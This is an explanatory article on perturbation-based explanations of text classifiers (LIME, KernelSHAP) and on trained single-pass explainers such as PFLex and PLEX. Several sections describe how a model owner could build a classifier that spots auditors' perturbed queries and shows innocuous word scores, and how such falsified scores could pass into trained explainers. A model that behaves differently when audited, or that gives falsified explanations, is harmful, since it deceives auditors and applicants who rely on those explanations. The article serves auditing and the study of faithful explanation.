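# Explaining text classifiers without perturbing the input, and whether this prevents manipulated explanations

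## How LIME and SHAP explain a text classification, and who could falsify the result

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or legitimate email, positive or negative film reviews, and job applications to read or reject. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their predictions from millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a single prediction after it has been made. For text, these methods usually produce an attribution, a list of scores for how much each word contributed to the prediction.

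LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods for computing attributions. Both rely on perturbation. They alter the text, usually by deleting words, run the classifier on the altered copies, and compute each word's score from how the output changes. This approach works on any classifier, but a model's owner can mislead both methods by building a model that behaves differently on the altered copies. One proposed remedy is to explain a new text without running the classifier on altered copies of it. Whether such explanations are harder to falsify depends largely on how the word scores are produced and who has a motive to falsify them.

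### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and one of its examples shows how word scores can reveal a problem that test accuracy does not. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. But the word scores for one post put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

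LIME does not try to explain the classifier as a whole. It approximates the classifier near one text with something simple enough to read, a weighted sum of words. All it requires is the ability to send texts to the classifier and receive probabilities back. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default implementation closely enough to follow it by hand. For a text with $d$ distinct words it runs as follows:

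1. Pick a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, each value equally likely. Pick $s$ of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
2. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability of the category in question.
3. Give the altered copy a weight according to how much of the text survives: $\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$. The term $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$ is the cosine distance between the copy and the original, with each represented as a row of ones and zeros for words present and absent. The bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
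4. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies, then fit a linear function of word presence to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more. The coefficients of that function are the word scores.

In the notation of Ribeiro and his co-authors, the explanation of a text $x$ is the function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

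Here $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, which for text limits $g$ to a chosen number of words. The default software fits $g$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that slightly shrinks the coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau note that this makes almost no difference with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words.

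LIME's neighbourhood is wider than the word "local" suggests. Every value of $s$ is equally likely, so the average copy has lost slightly more than half of its distinct words, and by the formula above a copy missing exactly half still gets a weight of about 0.5, against 1 for the untouched text. The scores also depend on the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their experiments, using the same text and classifier, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They also prove that the scores settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number of copies their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so the result guarantees little for an ordinary review. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular, despite documented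 instability when users run it repeatedly on the same input.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature present:

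$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i .$$

For text, $M$ is the number of words and $\phi_i$ the score of word $i$. They then proved that only one choice of scores meets three conditions at once. The scores and the base value must add up exactly to the model's output for the text (local accuracy). A feature missing from the original input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a word contributes as much as before or more, whatever other words are present, its score must not go down (consistency). The scores that meet these conditions are the Shapley values,

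$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the words, $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The factorials have a plain reading. Put the words into an empty text one at a time, in every possible order; note how far the output moves when word $i$ arrives; take the average.

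This can be done in full for a three-word review. Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a review is positive, and the review is "not good film". Its three words have eight subsets, including the empty text and the whole review.

| Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" | LIME weight | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| not | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1/3 |
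| good | 0.9 | 0.24 | 1/3 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1/3 |
| not good | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1/3 |
| not film | 0.4 | 0.76 | 1/3 |
| good film | 0.9 | 0.76 | 1/3 |
| not good film | 0.2 | 1 | infinite |

Adding "film" never changes the probability, so its Shapley value is 0. In half of all orders, "not" comes before "good" and lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. In the other half, it comes after "good" and lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, a change of −0.7, so its average is −0.4. "Good" adds 0.4 when it comes before "not" and subtracts 0.2 when it comes after (from 0.4 to 0.2), which averages to +0.1. The three scores sum to −0.3, the change in probability from the empty text (0.5) to the full review (0.2).

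Listing every subset soon becomes impractical, since twenty words already have more than a million. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, avoids the full list by turning the problem into a weighted regression like LIME's, which it can run on a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and weights each altered copy by

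$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of words left in. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and for the full one. These infinite weights mean that the fit must match the classifier exactly at both ends: in the example $\phi_0=0.5$, and the three scores must sum to −0.3. The other six texts each get a weight of 1/3. With those two constraints put in, and the common factor of 1/3 left out, the squared error over the six texts simplifies to

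$$2(\phi_{\text{not}}+0.4)^2+2(\phi_{\text{good}}-0.1)^2+2\phi_{\text{film}}^2+0.36,$$

which is smallest at −0.4, +0.1 and 0, the same values as before. The leftover 0.36 is the part of the classifier's behaviour that no sum of word scores can reproduce. The fitted function gives "good" on its own a probability of 0.6, for instance, where the classifier gives 0.9.

LIME's weights produce different scores. With the default sampling and bandwidth, "not good film" gets roughly −0.45 for "not", +0.05 for "good" and +0.1 for "film", and the fitted function gives the full review about 0.4 instead of 0.2. So "film", which has no effect, scores higher than "good". The cause is visible in the table. The two-word copies carry most of the weight, and "film" is missing from only one of them, "not good", which is also the only one that keeps the negation together and so has the lowest probability. The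 regression attributes part of that difference to "film". A three-word review is an extreme case, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME does give large scores to the decisive words in simple decision trees, and sensible scores for linear models. But the result illustrates Lundberg and Lee's general point that LIME's weights were chosen heuristically and that the regression does not return the Shapley values with them. Negation is a non-linear effect, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier version of the SHAP work, attributes the disagreement to such effects, which the two weightings divide differently among the features.

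Both calculations use the eight texts in the table, and only one of them is the review that the user wrote. This matters more here than the disagreement between the two results. "Good film" could pass for a terse review, but "not film" and an empty text hardly could. Such text is off-distribution, meaning unlike what the model receives in use. For a review of twenty different words, every subset but one is a text that nobody submitted, and many are gibberish. The explanation of one real decision therefore depends almost entirely on how the classifier behaves on other texts.

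"Absent" can also be defined in different ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, distinguish three common readings of $v(S)$. The first replaces the missing features with a fixed reference value, and deleting words amounts to this. The second fills the gaps with values drawn from other data and averages the model's outputs. The third averages the output over real inputs that share the features in $S$, so the value for "film" alone would be the average probability over actual reviews that contain the word "film". The last two readings lead to different Shapley values unless the features are statistically independent, which words are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the average over real inputs, because most models cannot handle arbitrary gaps in their input, and offered feature independence as an optional assumption that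 makes this average simpler to compute. The uniqueness theorem applies to a given $v$ and does not determine which $v$ to use. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Faithfulness and the deletion test

When two methods disagree about "film", the more faithful explanation is the one that more accurately reflects what the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can have one without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, but the highlighting would not reflect how the classifier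 worked. Anyone who falsifies an explanation wants it to be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case, for example when a judge reads such an explanation next to a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They cite the SHAP paper as an example of work that confuses the two properties. Lundberg and Lee told online workers how a simple score was calculated, asked them to divide the credit for it among the inputs, and found that SHAP agreed with their answers better than LIME did. The workers knew the rule, so their answers were more than impressions, but the experiment measured agreement with people's sense of fair credit.

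Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody has a record of a neural network's reasons to compare with the explanation. Ribeiro and his co-authors avoided this problem by testing LIME on models simple enough to read, logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review of a book or DVD. LIME recovered over 90% of the words these models used. This is decent evidence for small models that count words, but rather weak evidence for neural networks that respond to word order and context. For models that are too complex to read, researchers use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

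The most common indirect measure for word scores is the deletion test, which removes the words that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability falls. In the example, the classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.8. An explanation that ranks "not" first does well, because removing "not" leaves "good film" and lowers that probability to 0.1, while one that ranks "film" first does badly, because removing "film" doesn't change the probability. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two refinements. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from removing the top-ranked words, which is 0.7 for "not". Sufficiency is how closely those words alone reproduce the prediction. "Not" alone gives "negative" a probability of 0.6, which is 0.2 below the original.

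Tests of this kind assume that each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. It fails in the example, where "good" has a Shapley value of +0.1 towards "positive", but deleting it from the review raises the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.4. The Shapley value averages the word's positive effect when it stands alone and its negative effect when it follows "not", while the deletion test measures only the negative effect. The test also runs the classifier on shortened texts, so it relies on off-distribution text, which is what makes LIME and SHAP vulnerable. Critics doubt the test partly for that reason.

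### Who could falsify an explanation, and how

A developer debugging a model gains nothing from a false explanation of it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such settings cooperative and contrast them with adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient of the explanation want different things. Their main example is a bank that must explain a loan refusal to an applicant who may contest it as discriminatory. The bank picked the model, usually runs the explanation software, and knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. University admissions, job applications and bail decisions have the same structure.

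The obvious suspect in a setting like this is the model's owner, who can build or alter the model so that its explanations mislead. This is called model-side manipulation. Suppose a firm's screening model marks down applications that mention parental leave, and the firm wants to keep those decisions but have the auditor see high scores on "experience" and "qualifications" instead. The firm controls the architecture, training and weights, and can spend months on the manipulation. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the general attack as a search for model weights that keep the predictive performance but hide what the explanations might have revealed. It notes that the attacker usually looks for a single setting of the weights that corrupts the explanations of many inputs at once, which would appeal to the firm because one alteration could cover every applicant.

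In input-side manipulation, someone who controls only the text edits it so that the explanation changes but the prediction stays the same. The model itself may not have been tampered with. In the same paper's scheme, the editor either steers the explanation towards a chosen target or tries to spoil it as much as possible. The motives are less obvious than a bank's because the decision does not change. For example, someone who expects a filter to flag their abusive post might reword it so that the highest scores fall on harmless words. A human moderator who reads the explanation may then conclude that the filter made a mistake and restore the post. A critic of the system could also use this trick to show that its explanations are worthless. Each edit affects only one text, so the damage is narrower than with a doctored model.

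Owners also have an easier option that requires no tampering: they can choose the attribution method that gives the explanation they want. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on one prediction of one model, trained on census data about income, and got four clearly different explanations. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first feature, while another method gave most of it to the ninth. Their experiments used tables of personal attributes, not text, but the different scores for "not good film" suggest that owners of text classifiers could do the same.

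An auditor's options for dealing with a doctored model depend on access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also examine the weights and internal activations and compute gradients (how much the output changes with small changes in each part of the input). They report that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of leading systems had mostly been black-box. They write that an auditor limited to queries can attribute a decision to parts of the input only by modifying the input and observing the output, as LIME and KernelSHAP do. An auditor who also has the weights can use gradient-based methods.

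*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the legal and practical minimum, partly because the results of querying a system are guaranteed to match how it behaves in practice. This holds well enough for ordinary inputs, but it fails when the owner can tell the auditor's queries from those of real users. A stream of 5,000 copies of one application with random words missing is not hard to recognise. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

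More access to the model helps an auditor less when the text itself has been edited. An auditor who has every weight and computes the scores correctly will still get the scores the editor wanted, unless the auditor also has an unedited version to compare. An editor with access to the weights can also use gradients to search for a suitable edit, though Casper and colleagues note that such searches are harder in text than in images because a word cannot change by a small amount.

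Model owners often refuse to hand over weights because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the owner's servers. This would let outside auditors use gradient-based explanation methods, but they would have to trust that the owner's interface runs the same model that makes the decisions.

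## The case for dropping perturbation, and explainers trained to predict word scores

A classifier needs one run to make a decision, but LIME with its default settings needs 5,000 more to explain it. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) timed KernelSHAP, another method of this kind, on a classifier of Yelp restaurant reviews built on BERT, a language model often adapted for classification. With 200 altered copies of a review, an explanation took 3.47 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, more than 150 times as long as the prediction. With 8,000 copies, it took about two minutes. A developer examining one decision can wait that long, but a firm that has to explain every rejected application probably can't. Larger classifiers also need more computation for each run.

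Using fewer copies saves time, but because the deletions are random, it also makes scores vary more between runs on the same text. Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with five random seeds on 500 reviews and compared the word rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

| Altered copies per review | Seconds per explanation | Correlation between runs | Top-five words that two runs share |
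|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 3.47 | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| 2,000 | 33.40 | 0.37 | 2.45 |
| 8,000 | 123.29 | 0.63 | 3.73 |

At 200 copies, a typical number in published work, two runs share about one of their top five words. The correlation was higher on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, at 0.24 with 200 copies and 0.76 with 8,000. In both tasks, rankings were less stable for longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that particular words and phrases often decide a prediction, and that a limited sample of copies is less likely to capture them all in a longer text.

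This instability could also help a dishonest owner. A bank that dislikes an explanation can keep changing the random seed until a harmless word ranks highest. An applicant who reruns the software and gets a different explanation can't prove manipulation that way, because results also vary between runs without manipulation.

More computing power would reduce both problems, but the altered texts would still be off-distribution. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, objects that masking or replacing words destroys the meaning of a text, and the classifier's answers to such texts may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. Suppose the short reviews in a classifier's training data were mostly complaints, so it tends to predict "negative" for any very short text. Deleting words then lowers the probability of "positive" whatever the words were, and LIME wrongly attributes the effect of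 length to the words, even though no one has manipulated the explanation.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest owner can exploit the difference between altered and real inputs to get innocuous LIME and SHAP explanations for a classifier that discriminates by race or gender. All the data were tabular, but sentences with random words missing are probably at least as easy to distinguish from real inputs as altered table rows are, since the deletions break the grammar.

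Without perturbation, the owner would lose this opportunity, at least when a new text is explained. If the word scores come from the same run as the decision, the explainer sends no separate queries for the model to answer differently. Another remedy is to make the altered copies realistic enough to pass for real text, but each explanation would still need many runs.

### How PFLex and PLEX score words

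Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, at Loughborough University, have proposed two versions of an explainer that runs the classifier only once for each new text. *PFLex* (2025) tested one version on classifiers of emotion and depression. *PLEX* (2025) added classifiers of fake news and of fake news about COVID-19.

PFLex and PLEX both build on the way BERT classifies text. BERT splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts an extra classification token, CLS, in front of them. It represents each token by a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version, and passes the vectors through twelve layers, which update each vector using information from the others. The classifier computes its prediction from the final CLS vector, which summarises the whole text. BERT also produces a final vector for each word, and both methods use these vectors to score the words.

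The idea is that a word that matters to the decision should end up with a vector close to the CLS vector. To check this, Rahulamathavan and colleagues took 100 sentences, ran LIME on them and picked out the words with high scores. In BERT's first layer these words tended to lie far from the CLS vector, and by the last layer they had moved much closer. But distance alone did not reproduce LIME's scores well enough, so the researchers trained a small network to turn the vectors into scores. To explain a new text:

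1. Run the classifier once on the unaltered text, and keep the final CLS vector and the final vector of each word.
2. Pass the CLS vector through the small network, which compresses it to 64 numbers, $e_{cls}$. Pass each word's vector through the same network, with the same weights, to get $e_w$. Engineers call this arrangement a Siamese network.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two results,

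$$s_w=\frac{e_{cls}\cdot e_w}{\lVert e_{cls}\rVert\,\lVert e_w\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

4. Report $s_w$ as the word's score.

The small network learns from LIME or SHAP scores which words should end up close to the CLS vector. For PFLex, the researchers ran LIME on about 1,000 sentences for each of six emotions and 800 for each of the two depression categories, and used the scores as labels. For PLEX, they used 400 sentences per category and trained two networks for each of the four tasks, one on LIME's scores and one on SHAP's.

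The two methods use different loss functions, the formulas that measure how far the network's scores are from what training aims for. Write $f$ for a word's LIME or SHAP score and $s$ for the similarity that the network computes. The PLEX loss for that word is

$$\alpha\,|f|\,|s-f|,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. It reaches its minimum when $s$ equals $f$, so the network learns to copy the label. The factor $|f|$ makes errors on words with large scores count for more, whether those scores are positive or negative. It also means that a word with a label of exactly zero has no influence on training. If the network gives such a word a high score, the loss does not change.

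The PFLex loss, as printed, is a sum over a group of words:

$$-\sum_i f_i s_i+\lambda\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

The first term rewards the network for giving a word a similarity with the same sign as its label, and the second discourages values near +1 and −1. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. Each word then contributes

$$s^2-fs=\left(s-\tfrac{f}{2}\right)^2-\tfrac{f^2}{4}.$$

The network cannot change the last term, so the contribution is smallest at $s=f/2$, which is half the LIME score. For other positive values of $\lambda$ the minimum is at $f/(2\lambda)$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ would have made the LIME score the target. Halving every score changes neither the signs of the scores nor the order of the words, so it does not affect the paper's comparisons with LIME. But a PFLex score of 0.2 corresponds to a LIME score of 0.4, so anyone who reads it as a LIME score will underestimate the word's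 influence by half.

The paper attributes the training to GRPO, a method inspired by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. However, the printed loss is just ordinary least-squares regression on LIME scores divided by two. The paper also describes words with negative labels as unimportant, but a negative LIME score means that the word counts against the category, and such a word can matter a great deal.

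The review "not good film" illustrates what an explainer would learn from each loss. These are the review's approximate LIME scores for the category "positive", with the similarity that minimises each loss.

| Word | LIME score | PLEX target | Weight of the word in PLEX | PFLex target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.225 |
| good | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | +0.025 |
| film | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

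A trained network will not match these targets exactly, because one set of weights has to fit tens of thousands of words. But it is trained toward the values in the table, including LIME's mistaken label for "film", which PLEX weights twice as heavily as the label for "good".

### How closely the scores match LIME's

The main evidence for both methods is a deletion test, which the papers call a stress test. On the emotion task, the classifier was right on 93% of tweets when it saw every word. Removing the word that PFLex ranked highest cut the classifier's accuracy to 34.20%, and removing LIME's top word cut it to 19.77%. Random guessing among six equally common emotions would be right about 17% of the time. So PFLex usually finds a word that the prediction depends on, but LIME does so more often, and the gap in accuracy is about one tweet in seven.

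LIME has an advantage in this test because it has already deleted words from the same tweet and recorded how the classifier's output changed, while PFLex has to predict the effect from vectors. Deletion tests also alter the text, so the main evidence that PFLex can work without perturbation when it generates an explanation still relies on perturbation.

In their abstract, Rahulamathavan and colleagues report over 90% agreement between PFLex and LIME. That figure is the cosine similarity between the two methods' scores for only the top-scoring tenth of the words. Over all words, it is 60%. In a 30-word tweet, the top tenth is three words, and two lists of three positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when one of them is uninformative. For example, if LIME scored three words in the ratio 3:2:1 and another method scored all three equally, the cosine similarity would still be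 0.93.

*PLEX* claims more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP in its abstract and "up to 92%" in its introduction, but its word-by-word comparison with LIME on the emotion task gives lower numbers. The two methods choose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, which is a good result because a random pick from a tweet of average length would match about 5% of the time. The overlap falls to 55% for the top two words and to about 50% for the top three. An overlap of 55% means that the two-word lists share 1.1 words on average. Matching top words account for nearly 0.8 of that, so the methods can agree on both words in at most about three tweets out of ten. The overlap rises again for longer lists, as it must, because two lists that contain every word of a tweet overlap completely.

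The published results closest to 92% concern the sign of the scores. On the depression task, PLEX and SHAP agreed on whether a word counted for or against the category for more than 75% of all words. Agreement rose to 91% when the researchers excluded words with scores below 0.01 in absolute value, and to 98% with a cut-off of 0.05. This is a much easier test than agreeing on which words matter most, because random guessing would get the sign right half the time. PLEX and LIME usually agree on the top word but often differ on the top three.

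The figures do not show which method is right when the methods disagree. LIME's rankings change from run to run, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in LIME. In PLEX's deletion test, the classifier's accuracy fell similarly whichever method chose the words to remove. But for tweets expressing anger and surprise, removing PLEX's words lowered accuracy more than removing LIME's or SHAP's.

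### What the saving in computation consists of

*PLEX* reports how many billions of arithmetic operations each method needs. For the emotion and depression classifiers, which share an architecture, the number of operations for LIME or SHAP divided by the number for PLEX is almost exactly the number of altered copies.

| Altered copies | Average words | LIME or SHAP | PLEX | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
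| 256 | 10 | 261 | 1.02 | 256 |
| 512 | 10 | 523 | 1.02 | 513 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 1,917 | 1.87 | 1,025 |
| 2,048 | 20 | 3,829 | 1.87 | 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 11,147 | 2.72 | 4,098 |
| 8,192 | 30 | 22,294 | 2.72 | 8,196 |

The saving comes from skipping the altered copies, each of which requires one run of the classifier. PLEX needs only one run, and its small network adds almost no computation. Any other method that explains a text in one run would save about as much. The ratio is somewhat lower for the larger COVID-19 classifier, from about 199 to 7,282, and is between 72 and 2,391 for the fake-news classifier.

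The abstract claims a saving of four orders of magnitude, which is approximately right at 8,192 copies, but at 256 copies the saving is between two and three orders. The saving in time is smaller because a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. Explaining a short sentence with 256 copies took 5.67 seconds, compared with 0.52 for PLEX. Explaining a longer sentence with 8,192 copies took 113 seconds, compared with 0.55 for PLEX.

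The paper also says that the computation required by LIME and SHAP grows exponentially with sentence length, but its figures do not show this. Longer sentences also got more copies in the experiment, so the results mix the effects of length and number of copies. With a fixed number of copies, total computation grows only as fast as the computation for a single run. Longer texts may well need more copies for a stable result, as the KernelSHAP experiments suggest, but the user chooses how many to use.

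PLEX also requires hours of computation before it can explain anything. Producing the labels took about an hour per task with LIME and three hours with SHAP, and training each network took about six hours. For the emotion task, the researchers had to run LIME on 2,400 sentences, so PLEX starts to save runs of the classifier only after it has explained about as many new sentences. Anyone who retrains the classifier would probably also have to produce new labels and train a new explainer, because both the labels and the vectors come from the old classifier.

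### False labels

PFLex and PLEX do not run the classifier on altered copies of a new text. The main objection to them is that the word scores they are trained on come from LIME or SHAP, which did run the classifier on altered copies of the training texts. If those scores are false, the network learns to produce false scores.

The screening model marks down applications that mention parental leave, but suppose the firm has built it so that, on altered copies, only "experience" and "qualifications" seem to matter. To train a PLEX network for this model, someone first has to run LIME on several hundred applications. The model detects LIME's altered copies and returns innocuous outputs, so the training labels give high scores to "experience" and "qualifications". The network learns this pattern and repeats it for each new applicant in a single run, without sending the model any altered copies.

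This would leave an auditor worse off than LIME does in one respect. An auditor who suspects that a model recognises LIME's altered copies can alter the text in some other way and see whether the scores change. With a finished PLEX network, the auditor has nothing comparable to vary. The network gives the same scores every time, and an auditor could easily mistake that consistency for reliability.

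Random errors in the labels largely cancel out during training, because the network has to fit many similar words at once and so learns something close to a typical label for each kind of word. This may be why PLEX occasionally did better than the methods it learned from. Errors from deliberate falsification don't cancel out, because they all go in the same direction, and more training texts only make the false pattern clearer.

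The two losses might differ in how well they hide the words the firm wants hidden. In the false labels, "parental" and "leave" have scores near zero. With a label of zero, the PFLex loss for a word reduces to $s^2$, so the network would learn to hide these words by scoring them near zero. The PLEX loss gives them almost no weight, so training barely constrains their scores. The network might then give "parental" a high score because its vector lies close to the CLS vector. This follows only from the formulas, and an auditor could not rely on it.

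Rahulamathavan and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that relying on LIME's scores in training "may introduce biases from perturbation-based methods". They propose self-supervised training, in which the network would learn from the classifier's internal vectors without outside scores. They do not specify what it would be trained to predict, and finding a suitable target looks difficult. The obvious candidate is the distance between a word's vector and the CLS vector, which they had already found insufficient. Self-supervised training would also make the explanation depend entirely on vectors that the model's owner controls. *PLEX* proposes future work on other vectors, similarity measures and network designs, but not on replacing the training labels.

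Both papers call their method robust, but neither tested it against an adversary who doctors the classifier or edits the text to change the explanation, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. PFLex's claim rests on the deletion test, and PLEX's rests on the same test and on similar results across tasks and sentence lengths.

### Learning from something other than LIME

PFLex and PLEX are trained explainers, a type of method that goes back several years. Researchers often call the approach amortised explanation, because it does a large amount of computation once, during training, and then uses the result to explain many texts. The most useful way to distinguish these explainers is by what they learn from, since that determines whether the objection about false labels applies to them.

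Yang and colleagues also trained an explainer on existing scores, but took more care over the quality of the labels. They estimated Shapley values by adding the words of a text one at a time in 25 random orders. Scores from two runs on the Yelp reviews had a correlation of 0.84, far higher than with KernelSHAP, but each text took about three minutes. They found that about 5,000 labelled reviews were enough for good results, though labelling that many at this speed would take one processor more than ten days. Once trained, their explainer scored a new text in less than 50 milliseconds, up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 perturbed copies of each text.

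The trained explainer's scores correlated with the reference labels better than those of KernelSHAP with 2,000 copies on the reviews (0.61 against 0.51), but worse on the sentence pairs (0.42 against 0.60). In a deletion test it beat KernelSHAP with 200 copies but not with 2,000. Once trained, it always gives the same scores for a given text, but those scores depend on the random seed used in training. When Yang and colleagues retrained the explainer on the same data with different seeds, the rankings from different versions correlated at about 0.76. With a tenth of the data, the correlation fell to 0.40 on the reviews and 0.45 on the sentence pairs. An owner could therefore train several explainers and keep the one that gives the most flattering explanation.

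This explainer is a separate BERT model that computes scores from the text alone, whereas PLEX uses the classifier's vectors. If the owner replaced the classifier after training, the explainer's scores would still reflect the old one. Yang and colleagues could improve the scores by combining them with a few extra rounds of deletion on the new text, although this reintroduces perturbation. Five rounds raised the correlation on the reviews from 0.61 to 0.71.

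Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give their explainer much less freedom. Their method, AT2, explains text that a language model has written rather than a classification, by scoring the parts of the input that influenced it. It uses attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it produces a new one. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in components called attention heads, and some heads are far more informative than others. AT2 learns a single coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head and scores part $i$ of the input by

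$$w_i=\sum_h \theta_h A_h(i),$$

where $A_h(i)$ is the average attention that head $h$ pays to that part.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the coefficients by taking 2,000 examples, blocking the model's attention to random parts of each one 32 times, and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in output. This took about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat such experiments on every example, and took less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients fitted on a general dataset worked about as well as those fitted on the target task. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that reason about images, using the attention weights to predict the effect of blocking attention to a region.

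AT2 still learns from a model's responses to altered inputs, so a model that responded falsely to the blocking could corrupt AT2's coefficients. However, a weighted sum of attention heads can represent fewer false patterns than a network that reads word vectors. Words are not among AT2's inputs, so it could learn to give "experience" a high score only if some head attended to such words in particular. This suggests that a simpler explainer might be harder to corrupt, though the experiments did not test this.

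An explainer can also be trained without precomputed scores. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer to produce a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each token. They multiplied each token's vector by its number before passing it to a classifier whose weights stayed fixed. The explainer's loss rewards masks that preserve the correct prediction. It also rewards masks that leave the classifier unsure when inverted to keep only the supposedly irrelevant tokens. Other terms keep the masks from revealing too much or too little and favour continuous stretches over scattered tokens.

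Their classifier sorted DNA sequences by the organism they came from. At the broadest level, where it chose among four groups, its accuracy was 99.05% on the full sequences, 98.39% on the masked ones and 46.70% with the masks inverted. The masks had clearly preserved relevant information. But when Berman and colleagues rounded the mask values to 0 or 1, so that each token was either fully visible or fully hidden, accuracy dropped to 76.42%, apparently because the classifier had been using tokens that the mask had only dimmed. The explainer also still learned from the classifier's outputs on dimmed vectors, which do not occur in normal use and which a manipulated model could in principle detect.

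Mihaila avoids altering the input by training an explainer, ExpNet, to predict whether a person would mark a token as a reason for the label. ExpNet uses 24 attention weights for each token from BERT's last layer. People annotated the training data for hate speech. For film reviews and a task on grammatical errors, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated the training texts and people annotated the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of the tasks at a time and tested it on the third. On all three, it agreed with the human annotations better than LIME, SHAP and eleven other methods. Its F1 score on hate speech, which penalizes both missed and wrongly marked words, was 0.473, against 0.396 for the next-best method.

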